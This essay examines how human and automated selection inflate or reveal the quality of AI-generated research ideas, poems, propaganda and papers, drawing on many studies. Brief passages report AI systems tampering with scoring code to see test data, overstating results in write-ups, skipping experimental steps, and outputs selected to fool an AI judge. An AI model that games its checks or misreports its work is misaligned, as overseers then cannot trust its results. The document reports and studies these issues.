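The selector who finds the best ideas gets the lowest review scores. The other two get identical scores, although one finds ideas three times as far above the pool average. More reviews would not separate these two if the new reviewers had the same taste.

Breeders face a similar problem, because selecting for one trait also changes related traits. *Genetic parameters and potential of reducing tail and ear damage in pigs* calculates the change in the second trait as the change in the first multiplied by the correlation between them. The same rule applies to a selector who recognises quality only through features that reviewers also respond to. If this selector raises review scores by 0.68 standard deviations, and the correlation between review scores and quality is 0.35, then quality rises by only 0.24 standard deviations.

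#### Selection is enough to fool a judge

A large pool contains ideas that happen to look better than they are, and a selector with the wrong preferences will find them even if nobody wrote a deceptive proposal. Reddy M and Karmakar asked a language model to write code that would fool an AI judge into giving it a high score, and the attempt failed. They then searched through ordinary, honest attempts and found some that the judge greatly overrated.

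More candidates can make this worse. In the simplest test, a judge looked only at surface features of short programs, while the real score was the share of test cases each program passed. Programs chosen at random scored about 0.08. As the pool grew, the real score of the judge's favourite rose until there were about 512 candidates, then fell back to 0.10 with 2,048. A perfect judge reached 0.83. In a larger and more realistic version, the weak judge's results levelled off instead of falling. The simple formula can't produce a fall because it assumes that ideas the judge scores higher are better on average, even at the extremes.

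It is hard to say how much of this affects research proposals, but a proposal can apparently read well while experts doubt that it would work. In the study by Zhong and colleagues, eleven reviewers scored AI proposals and published 2026 papers without knowing which was which. On a scale from 0 to 100, the AI proposals scored 4 points lower than the papers on presentation and 20 points lower on expected success. Proposals from DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored higher than the papers on soundness, presentation and contribution, but lower on feasibility and expected success.

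But those reviewers did notice the difference, so they weren't completely swayed by good presentation. They also recognised 86% of the AI proposals as AI-generated, and some may have scored those lower as a result.

#### What shared taste does to the bounds

Apart from sampling error, the human-selected score is still a lower bound on the highest *review score* the pool could produce, but no longer on the quality of the pool's best ideas. If the taste part is large, the reviewers might give Si's picks a higher average than even the best ideas deserve.

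Taste distorts the comparison with human-written ideas more, because those ideas weren't selected from a larger pool and only the AI scores are raised. It also raises the scores of the ranker's picks if Claude 3.5 Sonnet shared the reviewers' preferences. Si and colleagues rewrote every proposal in the same style, which should reduce σ_T but leaves in any fashionable method or superficially clever combination of two techniques.

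To measure the two parts separately, researchers need some test of quality that doesn't depend on reading the proposals. Other fields have one.

### Tasks with a reliable checker

A formal proof is written in a language that a computer can check. The program Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, and elegance doesn't matter. If a model writes 100 attempts at a theorem and one is valid, checking them all with Lean will identify it, so selection is perfect and requires no taste.

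For such tasks, researchers can measure perfect selection directly with *pass@K*, another name for coverage: the share of problems that at least one of *K* attempts solves. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* uses it to define the *generation-verification gap*:

generation-verification gap = pass@*K* − success rate after selection

The success rate is the share of problems for which the selector picks a correct answer. A large gap means the model often produces correct answers that the selector does not pick.

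*Selecting or Solving?* (2026) gives a recent example with questions about long videos. The model Qwen3.5-27B answered each question eight times.

| How the answer was chosen | Questions correct |
|---|---|
| One attempt at random | 55.6% |
| Most common answer | 58.9% |
| Best AI selector (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 62.0% |
| Perfect selection (pass@8) | 78.8% |

The best selector scored 62.0%, which is 16.8 points below the 78.8% of cases in which the right answer was among the eight. Both figures are useful, because the first alone doesn't show how often the right answer was available, and no existing system achieves the second.

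#### What pass@K can hide

A pool of answers can contain a correct one by chance. The video questions had six options each, so eight random guesses would include the right answer with probability 1 − (5/6)⁸, or 77%, almost as high as the model's pass@8 of 78.8%. The model was clearly doing better than guessing, since a single attempt was right 55.6% of the time. But most of the difference between that figure and pass@8 could come from lucky guesses that even an excellent selector would have no reason to prefer. This is less of a concern for long proofs, because random guessing would almost never produce a valid one.

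Research ideas are probably somewhere in between. Two hundred loosely sensible combinations of existing methods may well include a few that work, even if the model could not identify them. Finding them would then take knowledge that the selector has and the generator lacks. *Selecting or Solving?* separates selecting from solving by having the selector answer the same questions without seeing the candidates. GPT-5.6 Sol got 54.1% right on its own, so seeing the candidates added 7.9 points. The equivalent for human reranking would be to ask Si for his own ideas on each topic and score them.

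Repeated attempts at a problem also resemble each other, as repeated ideas do. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, notes that the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a MATH problem 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96% of them at least once. The real figure is 61%, because extra attempts add very little on the problems the model almost never solves, which are about a third of the total.

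#### When the checker makes mistakes

Pass@*K* measures perfect selection only if the checker is sound. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares automatic marking of maths solutions with marking by hand. The automatic scores were too high however many solutions the model wrote, and the problem was worse on harder questions.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed that a checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers also puts a ceiling on accuracy, which drawing more samples can't raise. Suppose a model is right 20% of the time, and its checker accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, the checker accepts 18 right answers and 8 wrong ones. A random accepted answer is therefore right 69% of the time, whether the model makes a hundred attempts or a million.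 The paper also found that when wrong answers have serious consequences, stopping after fewer than ten attempts is often best.

Asking several judges doesn't necessarily fix this. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, another set of maths problems, fooled at least six of eight AI judges. These shared mistakes resemble shared taste, but in maths they can be detected with an answer key.

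For research ideas, the equivalent of the generation-verification gap is the gain from perfect selection minus the actual gain, or (1 − ρ) × *i* × σ. For the person in the worked example, it would be about 1.5σ. Nobody can compute it for Si's picks, because the true quality of the rest of the pool is unknown.

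## What happened when the ideas were carried out

Running the experiments tests an idea independently of how well its proposal reads. In a follow-up at ICLR 2026, Si and colleagues paid researchers to turn some of the human and AI ideas from the 2024 study into finished projects. When new reviewers scored the results, the AI ideas no longer scored higher than the human ones.

### The execution study

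Forty-three researchers each carried out one idea. The AI had generated 24 of these ideas and people had written the other 19. The researchers named the topics they preferred, and the experimenters gave each a random idea on one of those topics without revealing its source. Random assignment kept researchers from choosing the ideas that looked most promising. The researchers had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper, and they spent 103 hours on average. They earned $20 an hour plus $600 for finishing. Another 23 people started but did not finish, nearly all for personal reasons.

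The researchers could change experimental details, such as the dataset, but not the core method. Si and colleagues checked every change. They stopped one project because the idea was so vague that the person carrying it out had to invent the method.

Fifty-eight reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews, or four to five per project. The review form was similar to the 2024 one, except that effectiveness now meant measured rather than expected results. Reviewers also rated how faithfully each project followed the original idea. These ratings were almost the same for AI ideas (6.42 out of 10) and human ideas (6.48), so careless handling of the AI ideas is unlikely to explain the results.

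| Score (1–10) | Human ideas, before → after | Change | AI ideas, before → after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 → 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 → 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 → 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 → 3.41 | −1.98 |

Neither group scored well, since a 3 on the overall scale is a clear rejection from a major conference and a 4 is still a rejection. But scores for the AI ideas fell much further, and the difference in decline between the two groups is significant on all four scores (p = 0.001 to 0.025).

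After execution, the human ideas scored higher than the AI ideas on every measure. The lead is significant on every measure except novelty when each review counts separately, but on none when each project counts once (p = 0.18 to 0.59). The published p-values suggest a standard error of about 0.3 for the overall score, so the true human lead could be between about zero and 1.2 points.

Scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas, but the final scores did not differ significantly. The difference in falls is larger than the final difference mainly because it adds two leads together. On the overall score, the AI ideas led by 0.79 before execution and the human ideas led by 0.56 afterwards, so the AI ideas fell by 1.35 more. Si and colleagues give a different explanation, that comparing each idea with its own earlier score removes the variation in quality between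 ideas. That would work if good proposals tended to become good projects, but in this study they mostly didn't, so the comparison removes little of the variation.

### Which AI ideas did people carry out?

The paper states that the ideas came from the earlier study, but not whether the 24 AI ideas were from the AI-selected set, the human-selected set or both. The execution scores therefore can't show whether Si's picks made better projects than the ranker's.

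Comparing averages can't settle the question either, because the executed AI ideas were an unusual sample of both sets. Before execution, their expected effectiveness scores averaged 6.00, compared with 5.48 for the full AI-selected set and 5.57 for the full human-selected set. The executed human ideas had averaged 4.83, slightly below the 5.10 average for all human ideas.

The AI ideas in this sample led the human ideas by 1.17 points on effectiveness before execution, compared with only 0.38 or 0.47 in the full study. Some of that extra lead was probably luck, and lucky scores tend to fall when new reviewers judge the same thing. If a more typical sample had done equally well after execution, the AI ideas' effectiveness scores would have fallen about 1.0 or 1.1 points more than the human ideas' scores, instead of 1.83 points more. That is still a large gap, but luck in the sample could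 account for around 40% of the published figure.

### Did better proposals become better projects?

Si and colleagues also calculated the correlation between each idea's ideation score and its execution score:

| Score | AI ideas (24) | Human ideas (19) |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −0.02 | −0.08 |
| Excitement | −0.32 | 0.21 |
| Effectiveness | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Overall | −0.09 | 0.16 |

Most of these correlations are close to zero. The largest in magnitude is negative, so the AI proposals that reviewers found more exciting tended to become slightly less exciting projects.

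If the true correlation on the overall score is zero, then ideation scores don't predict which projects will turn out well. Si's selection raised the overall ideation score by 0.49 points, but his picks might have produced no better projects than the ranker's. The best guess for the human-selected set's overall score after execution would be about 3.4, the average for the AI ideas that people carried out. The human-selected score would still estimate how highly experts could rate the system's proposals, but it would not be an upper bound on how good the finished research could be.

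However, 24 ideas are far too few to establish that the correlation is zero. The 95% confidence interval for the overall score runs from about −0.48 to 0.32. For excitement, it runs from −0.64 to 0.09, so even the negative correlation may be due to chance. A study of this size can reliably detect only correlations of about 0.55 or more.

Noisy reviews make a real relationship even harder to detect. Suppose the opinion reviewers share about a proposal has a correlation of 0.5 with the quality of the project, which would make that opinion quite useful for selection. Given how little the reviewers agreed in 2024, the measured correlation would be only about 0.2, and a study with 24 ideas would miss it about 85% of the time.

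The fall in the average AI score is firmer evidence than the correlations, because averaging mostly cancels out individual reviewers' errors, though not the errors they share. The fall suggests that reviewers shared an overly favourable view of the AI proposals.

Some AI ideas clearly worked out better than others. Si and colleagues printed eight randomly chosen projects in full, and the five from AI ideas had overall scores of 2.3, 4.0, 4.5, 4.8 and 5.0. A selector that could predict those scores would have picked much better ideas, but reviewers' opinions of the proposals apparently weren't much help. The experts tested by Wen and colleagues also made predictions with near-chance accuracy.

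### Why the AI ideas fell further

The people who carried out the ideas changed them a little. Si and colleagues counted an average of 3.1 changes per AI idea and 2.9 per human idea, all to experimental details. Some changes were repairs, such as removing a dataset that didn't exist. Others, such as using stronger baselines, may have made an idea look worse because stronger baselines are harder to beat.

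In six projects, all based on AI ideas, the researchers replaced the proposed human judges with automatic evaluation to save time and money. These judges were often to be native speakers or cultural experts. The proposal "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting" excited one reviewer partly because native speakers would take part. After a language model replaced them, another reviewer complained that the results were hard to trust.

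This is an example of a proposal that earned credit for work nobody was likely to do. But such proposals explain little of the overall result. When Si and colleagues left out all six ideas, the difference between the drops in overall score changed only from 1.35 to 1.38.

The researchers with AI ideas also spent less time on them, 94 hours compared with 113 for human ideas. This might have hurt their papers, although these researchers were somewhat more familiar with their topics, and reviewers rated code quality the same in both groups.

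A more important reason may be that reviewers of proposals tend to assume the method will work. One reviewer of the AI idea "Conceptual Pivot Prompting" wrote that it would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but admitted that the method might be useless. After execution, reviewers could judge the results. They criticised "Empathetic Cascading Networks", for example, because it barely improved on a basic prompt that asked for empathy.

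Reviewers also examined the finished projects more closely than the proposals. They commented on missing baselines, heavy computing requirements and poor generalisation, which they had almost entirely ignored when reviewing the proposals.

This optimism applied to human ideas too, so it can explain why AI ideas fell further only if it had raised their scores more. That is plausible, because reviewers in the 2024 study often described the human ideas as small extensions of methods that already worked. One wrote that an idea would not be groundbreaking, "but it will probably work". Assuming success can raise the score of an ambitious idea that is likely to fail much more than the score of a safe idea like that one.

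Selection may have widened the gap as well. The AI ideas were the top few percent of a large pool, while each human writer submitted a single idea. If a selector shares the reviewers' taste for certain kinds of proposal, as in the shared-taste model above, the selected ideas get inflated scores at first and can lose more when they are carried out. Individual reviewers' random errors can't cause this inflation, because neither Si nor the ranker saw the reviewers' scores before choosing.

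The study can't separate the effect of selection from a weakness in the generator, because every AI idea that participants carried out had already been selected. Having them also carry out some AI ideas drawn at random from the pool would help separate the two. If the random ideas' scores fell as far as those of the selected ideas, the problem would lie mostly in how the model writes proposals. If their scores started lower but ended at the same level, selection would have raised the review scores without finding better research.

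### Copied ideas that selectors missed

Some AI proposals have a flaw that even a successful experiment would not reveal, which is that somebody else has already published the idea. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for this on purpose. The experts examined 50 AI-generated documents:

- 36 new proposals from the 2024 study's own system, on 12 NLP topics that the experts knew well;
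- the four example proposals that Si and colleagues had published from the 2024 study;
- ten papers from the AI Scientist, the automated research system.

The experts scored each document from 1 (original) to 5. A 5 meant that the method matched, step for step, methods in one or two earlier papers. A 4 meant that a large part of the document was an uncredited mixture of two or three earlier works. Gupta and Pruthi then emailed the earlier papers' authors to check every score of 4 or 5.

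The original authors confirmed the copying in 12 of the 50 documents (24%). Including the cases where Gupta and Pruthi could not reach an author raises the figure to 36%. The confirmed cases included two of the four example proposals from the 2024 study, one with a score of 5 and the other with a 4, and three of the AI Scientist's ten papers. The other seven were among the 36 new proposals (19%).

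The system's novelty check missed all of these. It searches Semantic Scholar for similar papers and asks Claude 3.5 Sonnet whether any of the ten closest is substantially the same as the proposal. Gupta and Pruthi also had GPT-4o disguise the ideas from 480 real papers as new proposals, and judged common automated detectors inadequate for catching even these deliberate copies.

The exact rate of copying is uncertain. The experts were told to presume plagiarism, which probably made them stricter, and they examined no human-written proposals for comparison. Many human ideas also combine earlier methods, and the same experts might have given a few of them a 4. But the experts had limited time and could only detect copying from papers they already knew or found, so Gupta and Pruthi consider their figures a lower bound.

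The main lesson for human reranking is that a selector can't detect this flaw by reading the proposal. The reviewers in 2024 could search for related work, and many did, but they still rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ones. Si had about 1,400 proposals and could hardly have searched the literature thoroughly for each one. His picks may therefore have scored high on novelty partly because neither he nor the reviewers recognised similar earlier papers.

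Copying could raise an idea's effectiveness score, because the original method may have worked well. The AI ideas' novelty scores did fall by about a point after execution, while the human ideas' scores hardly changed. Perhaps the second group of reviewers found more of the earlier work, but the study did not test this.

### Letting experiments do the selecting

Reading proposals is a poor way to choose between them, but having human researchers run all the experiments and keeping the ideas that work would cost too much. At the execution study's average of 103 hours per idea, carrying out all 1,400 proposals would take about 144,000 hours and cost about $3.7 million in pay.

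Machines can do it far more cheaply if the task suits them. In 2024, Si and colleagues had tried using an agent to run the experiments, but it often skipped or changed steps, so the results were misleading. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, used newer models and narrower problems. Their system works in three stages:

1. A language model receives an idea and an existing program, and writes ten versions of the code changes that the idea requires. If a version can't be applied to the program, the model gets up to two chances to fix it. The system keeps the first version that can be applied.
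2. A scheduler waits for free processors and assigns the experiment to them.
3. The processors run the experiment and record its score.

The researchers set two tasks. In the first, the model started with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, and had to find a better way to train a small language model to solve maths problems. The score was accuracy on a fixed set of problems. In the second, it had to train another small model from scratch to reach a certain level of text prediction as quickly as possible. The researchers kept the scoring code out of the model's reach because, during development, models had repeatedly changed the program in ways that let it see the text it was supposed to predict.

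Running every idea and keeping the best comes close to perfect selection, at least by the chosen score. Claude 4.5 Sonnet proposed and ran 50 ideas for the maths task, and the best reached 60.4%, compared with 48.0% for the starting program. In a longer search on the same task, GPT-5's ideas for new algorithms averaged 44.5%, below the starting program, so a random pick would usually have lowered the score. The best of them reached 60.0%, 12 points above the starting program.

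#### Learning from the results

The longer search also used the results to generate new ideas. After a first round of 50 or 80 ideas, the model received earlier ideas with their scores. It wrote some new ideas that combined the strengths of the successful ones and others that were deliberately different. Over ten rounds, the search gave increasing weight to successful ideas.

| Task | Starting program | Best found by the search | Best human result |
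|---|---|---|---|
| Maths accuracy (higher is better) | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Training time (lower is better) | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

Selection alone does not explain these gains. On the training-time task, Si and colleagues compared three rounds of the search with generating the same number of ideas and keeping the best. The search was clearly ahead from the second round on, so the results helped the model write better ideas as well as pick them.

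The human result of 68.8% came from the best student in a Stanford course that set the same task as an assignment. The 2.1 minutes came from a public competition in which people build on each other's records. According to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, one human invention in that competition, the training method Muon, cut the time from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. The search cut the time by more than that in ten rounds, but it was still far behind what people had achieved together.

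#### Where the search stopped improving

Claude 4.5 Sonnet found the 69.4% solution early in the search, and later rounds did not beat it. The solution was a simpler version of GRPO with carefully tuned settings. GPT-5 also levelled off early. Only Claude 4.5 Opus kept finding better ideas as the search went on.

Si and colleagues also tried to train the model Qwen3-30B to propose better ideas by rewarding it for the results of its experiments. On the maths task, the average score rose from 25.3% to 34.3%, with failed experiments counted as zero, but the best score in each round did not improve. The model had learned to repeat a few safe ideas. On the training-time task, two simple ideas accounted for 51 of the 128 proposals at the start and 119 of 128 by the end.

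This is an example of the trade-off in the selection-gain formula between a pool's average and its variety. Training raised the average but left so little variety that even a perfect selector would have found nothing better than the untrained model's best ideas.

#### What an experiment can miss

An automated experiment can reject a good idea because of bad code. On the maths task, 84% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's ideas ran successfully when the same model wrote the code, but only 42% did when GPT-5 wrote it. Whether an idea fails therefore depends as much on the model that writes the code as on the idea itself, and the selection favours ideas that are easy to implement.

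The best score is also probably a little too high. The search tried hundreds of ideas and chose the winner by accuracy on the same problems that produced the 69.4%, so luck probably accounts for some of its score. Si and colleagues did not test whether the winning ideas work on other datasets or in larger models.

The method also needs a score that captures what people want from the research. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that agents have made progress on tasks where success is easy to verify, but that these tasks cover only a narrow part of research. Many of the 2024 proposals addressed topics such as cultural sensitivity or social bias, where choosing a good measure is much of the work.

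Even when a score is reliable, someone has to read it directly instead of relying on the agent's account. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol had achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 only 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the human method and still did not fully solve the task.

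Write-ups like these can make a method look better than it is, just as proposals can, which is a problem for anyone who uses either to select projects.

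## Other studies that let people select AI output

Researchers were picking out the best of a language model's output several years before Si and colleagues did so with research ideas. But a person's choice can do three quite different jobs, and it is easy to mistake one for another:

- In a *controlled condition*, judges also score output that the person did not pick. The difference between the two scores measures what the person's selection added.
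- In a *working system*, the person's choice is one of the steps that produce the result, such as deciding which experiments to run. The result then reflects what the person and the model can do together.
- In a *showcase*, people publish the outputs they liked without giving the number they rejected. This proves only that the model produced something that good at least once.

### Hand-picked poems and random ones

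*Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou* (Köbis and Mossink, 2020) is an early controlled comparison of AI poems selected by people with AI poems selected at random. The researchers gave the language model GPT-2 the first two lines of poems by professionals such as Maya Angelou and Hermann Hesse, and it wrote several continuations of each. Some readers saw the continuations that the two researchers agreed were best, and others saw continuations drawn at random from the same batches. Every reader saw ten pairs, each with one poem by a professional and one by GPT-2.

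In the first experiment, readers could not tell GPT-2's poems from those of amateurs (they were right 50.2% of the time). But the researchers had picked the GPT-2 poems themselves, using extra criteria such as rhyme or rhythm, which might have made the model look better than it was. They used the random draw to address this concern. Si and colleagues had the opposite concern, that a weak ranker made the AI's ideas look worse than they were.

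In the second experiment, 185 readers tried to identify the human poem in each pair, with a cash reward for accuracy. Another 384 chose the poem they liked more.

| Average out of ten pairs | Random GPT-2 poem | Hand-picked GPT-2 poem |
|---|---|---|
| Readers identified the human poem | 6.55 | 5.37 |
| Readers preferred the human poem | 6.69 | 6.23 |

Both differences are significant (p < 0.001 and p = 0.005). Guessing would give 5, so hand-picking removed about three quarters of the readers' advantage over guessing, but only about a quarter of the human poets' lead in popularity. Perhaps many random poems contained an obvious slip, such as a line that made no sense. Avoiding such poems is much easier than finding one that people prefer to a poem by Maya Angelou.

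*The author is dead, but what if they never lived?*, a 2025 study of Czech poetry, describes the differences made by hand-picking as small. This is accurate for popularity, which changed by less than half a pair in ten. The change in identification was larger, at 0.62 standard deviations, which is moderate by the usual standards.

Köbis and Mossink also conclude that readers could not reliably recognise the hand-picked poems. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence from directly comparing the two groups, because readers were right 53.7% of the time, with a confidence interval from about 50% to 58%. Si and colleagues did not make such a direct comparison between their two AI conditions.

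The poetry experiment also included a random sample, which the 2024 idea study lacked, so the difference between hand-picked and random poems measures the full gain from human selection.

The study still has some of the same weaknesses. The authors picked the poems themselves and had predicted that hand-picking would help. There were only ten pairs, apparently with one random poem in each, so a few unusually bad random poems could have exaggerated the effect.

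Human selection can make less difference on this kind of test with newer models. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), researchers asked a model for 30 poems after a workshop that had developed it as a poet. Fifty humanities students and graduates each labelled six randomly chosen poems, three by the model and three by established poets. They labelled 52% of the model's poems and 54% of the human ones as human, so they were right 51% of the time. If readers are already guessing, hand-picking can hardly make the poems harder to identify, although it might still make them better.

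### News and propaganda

The first experiment in *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020) tested the effect of a larger generator, not of a better selector. People read either a New York Times story on North Korea or a version written by one of three sizes of GPT-2, with 125 people per group.

An experiment on propaganda is a more useful comparison because it used two kinds of selection. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) took six articles from covert campaigns linked to Iran or Russia and had GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, write three articles on each article's topic. They asked 8,221 American adults whether they agreed with each original article's main claim.

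| What people read | Agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| No article on the topic | 24.4% |
| All 18 GPT-3 articles | 43.5% |
| The 16 GPT-3 articles that a person kept | 45.6% |
| All GPT-3 articles from an edited prompt | 46.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| Best of three GPT-3 articles per topic, edited prompt | 52.7% |

The person who removed two articles read each article and checked whether its title or text made the intended claim, without trying to judge how persuasive it was. For the overall average to rise by 2.1 points, those two must have scored about 19 points lower than the other articles on their topics. That gap is as large as the whole effect of a typical GPT-3 article, so the two probably persuaded almost nobody. A simple check was enough to find them, whereas Si had to choose between proposals that mostly made sense.

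After this check, the difference from the original propaganda was no longer statistically significant, and Goldstein and colleagues describe the two as equally persuasive. But the estimates still differ by 1.8 points, and a non-significant difference does not show that they are equal.

For the 52.7% in the last row, the researchers used survey results instead of a human selector. They took the article with the highest measured agreement on each topic, using the same survey that produced the score. This is close to perfect selection if quality is measured by readers' agreement, though luck makes the result look slightly better than it was. If the survey divided its readers evenly among 42 articles (six originals, 18 from the first prompt and 18 from the edited one), each article had about 390 readers. With groups of that size, the best of three equally persuasive articles would appear about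 2 points better than it was.

Even without those 2 points, the best articles reach nearly 51%, a few points above the original propaganda. Apart from luck, this is a true upper bound for anyone who picks one of those three articles per topic. Goldstein and colleagues could estimate it because they tested every article in a small pool. Testing all 1,400 research proposals would have been far more expensive. But a propagandist would need to recognise the best articles beforehand or, as the paper suggests, pay a crowd to do it.

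*Generative propaganda* compares articles that a real state-backed website published before and after it adopted AI tools. Readers of the later articles are judging the output of a working system, including any selection or editing by the site's staff.

### Choosing which experiments to run

AI research systems often include a person who selects ideas, because experiments cost money. *CodeScientist* (Jansen, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that combines recent papers with pieces of working code to invent experiments about AI agents, then writes the code and runs them. The system generated about 2,000 ideas. An expert looked through a sample, picked 50 that seemed feasible and different enough from each other, and wrote a brief comment on each. The system then tried each of the 50 five times.

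| Stage | Ideas remaining |
|---|---|
| Generated by the system | About 2,000 |
| Picked by the expert | 50 |
| Flagged by the system as having interesting results | 19 |
| Passed by at least two of three outside reviewers | 13 |
| Passed by an author who checked the code and reran the experiments | 6 |

The outside reviewers read only the papers that the system had written. They unanimously judged eight results to be at least minimally sound and new, but four of these failed the author's check. Three of the four disappeared when the author reran the experiment with more data. This is further evidence that reviewers' approval of a paper is a poor substitute for testing its result.

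Six successes out of 50 is 12%, but that rate depends on the expert's judgement. Six out of 2,000 is 0.3%, which is only a minimum for the whole pool because nobody tried the other 1,950 ideas. Neither figure is the success rate of the system without a person.

In an early pilot, Jansen and colleagues ran 100 ideas with no human input, and two results passed an internal review. They also reran the 50 ideas an expert had picked, this time without the expert's comments, and recovered four of the original six discoveries. This suggests success rates of roughly 2% with no human help, 8% with selection alone, and 12% with selection and comments.

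The gap between 2 in 100 and 6 in 50 is unlikely to be due to chance alone (p ≈ 0.02 in a simple test). But the pilot was not a proper control, because it used an early version of the system and no outside reviewers checked its two successes. The researchers warn that they had too few successes for firm comparisons, especially as CodeScientist often produced different code and results from the same plan.

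Some of the expert's contribution was probably just avoiding repetition. The researchers tried the similarity filter from the 2024 idea study, but it missed many near-duplicates, which someone had to remove by hand. Avoiding repeats of the same bad idea raises the success rate even if the expert isn't especially good at recognising promising research.

*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) used human selection similarly, but on a smaller scale. The researchers generated about ten ideas, removed some after human review, and found that others failed to beat the baseline. They wanted only one successful idea, and testing many more would have been expensive.

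Such results are directly useful to a laboratory that plans to employ an expert alongside the system. They are much less useful for predicting what will happen without the expert, because the expert's choices affected which experiments existed.

### Three papers chosen from 37

The most prominent case of human selection in AI research is the AI Scientist-v2, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI. In 2025 its developers submitted three papers the system had written to an ICLR workshop on negative results. Reviewers knew that some submissions were AI-generated but not which ones. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, enough for acceptance, and the developers withdrew it as planned. The other two scored too low to be accepted.

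According to Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Scientist-v2*, the developers picked three ideas from about 40, ran each several times and submitted the best manuscript for each. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, give more detailed and partly different numbers:

| Topic of the submitted paper | Ideas generated | Experimental attempts | Write-ups | Passed review |
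|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularisation | 25 (shared) | 8 | 24 | Yes |
| Label noise | 25 (shared) | 6 | 7 | No |
| Pest detection | 136 | 16 | 6 | No |

The first two papers came from the same 25 ideas, so there were 161 ideas and 37 write-ups in total. One of the 37 was good enough for the workshop, two were not, and nobody submitted the other 34. The pass rate for an unselected write-up could be as low as 3%. It was probably well below the rate for the selected ones, since the developers rejected drafts with faults such as broken citations and missing figures.

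One acceptance in three submissions is also weak evidence of how the chosen papers compare with human ones. The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, so three ordinary papers would get at most one acceptance about 22% of the time.

The two accounts differ on how much the people contributed. In the 2025 account, they chose manuscripts for "overall coherence and scientific quality", which requires scientific judgement. The criteria in the 2026 account are more mechanical, and a program could check many of them: whether the idea fitted the workshop, whether the code ran and matched the idea, and whether the formatting was correct.

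If the write-ups' quality followed a bell curve, a perfect selector choosing the best of 24 would pick one about 1.9 standard deviations above average. A selector with a validity of 0.35, the rough figure for expert reviewers in 2024, would on average pick one about 0.7 above. Selection could therefore have helped considerably even though nobody edited the text. The paper that passed was also chosen from the most write-ups, but three papers are far too few to confirm a pattern.

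The developers point out that the three papers would have existed without any filtering, along with many others and at greater cost. This is a good argument that the AI system wrote the successful paper by itself, but it does not show that the system could have found that paper among the 37. Yamada and colleagues note that they could have sent every paper to peer review, but then the reviewers would have done the selecting.

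Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, made a similar objection in TechCrunch's *Sakana claims its AI-generated paper passed peer review*. He said the result showed that "humans plus AI can be effective", not that AI alone could advance science. He is right if the question is how well the whole process works without people. But the developers asked only whether the system could produce at least one paper that passes review, which is called coverage in work on maths problems. They left precision, or how often its papers pass, for later.

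An automatic selector might have done part of the selection. The developers' own AI reviewer rated all three papers below the standard of a major conference. When the developers adjusted its instructions for a workshop, it rated only the successful paper above the threshold. But a random guess would pick the right paper out of three a third of the time, and people had already narrowed the field from 37.

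The paper that passed review had a serious flaw. When the developers examined its code, they found that about 57% of the test data overlapped with the training data, so a model could do well on the test by remembering answers.

### Examples with no denominator

A showcase gives readers even less information for judging a model. Köbis and Mossink mention The Economist's interview with GPT-2. Critics accused the magazine of making the model look more capable than it was by printing only the most coherent and funny replies.

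The number of rejected outputs matters because a rare success becomes likely with enough attempts. If each output has an independent probability *q* of being good, the chance of getting at least one good output in *N* attempts is

1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ

A model that succeeds on only 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and more than a 99% chance in 500. Readers can therefore learn almost nothing about a model's typical output from an impressive example unless they know how many attempts were made. The example can still disprove a claim that the model can't do something, if the task is too hard to solve by luck.

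Whether a rare success is useful depends on how easily someone can find it. A 1% success rate may be excellent for formal proofs, because a computer can check 100 attempts and keep the valid one. But reviewers in the 2024 idea study spent about 32 minutes on each research proposal, so a person would need around 53 hours to find one good idea in 100, and might still pick the wrong one.

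## How to read a human-selected result in a capability evaluation

The meaning of a human-selected score depends on the claim being tested. The table pairs three common claims with overall scores from the 2024 idea study, in which the human-written ideas averaged 4.68.

| Claim | Main evidence | Role of the human selector |
|---|---|---|
| The system can do this unaided | AI-selected score (4.85) | Outside help |
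| A skilled person with the system can do better | Human-selected score (5.34) | Part of what the claim is about |
| The model has ability that better tools could bring out | Gap between the two (0.49) | Stand-in for a better tool |

An unaided system has to pick its own ideas, so only the AI-selected score is evidence for the first claim. That score covers only proposals, so a claim that the system can do research unaided would also need results from experiments it ran itself.

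"Unaided" can include systems that get help from people. In an example protocol for testing dangerous abilities, METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, targets systems that can complete harmful tasks "without humans being the bottleneck". This includes systems that obtain human help for themselves, for instance by hiring people. By that definition, an agent that found an NLP researcher, paid them and had them rank its ideas would still be autonomous. The agent in the 2024 study did not arrange the ranking, since Si decided to do it himself.

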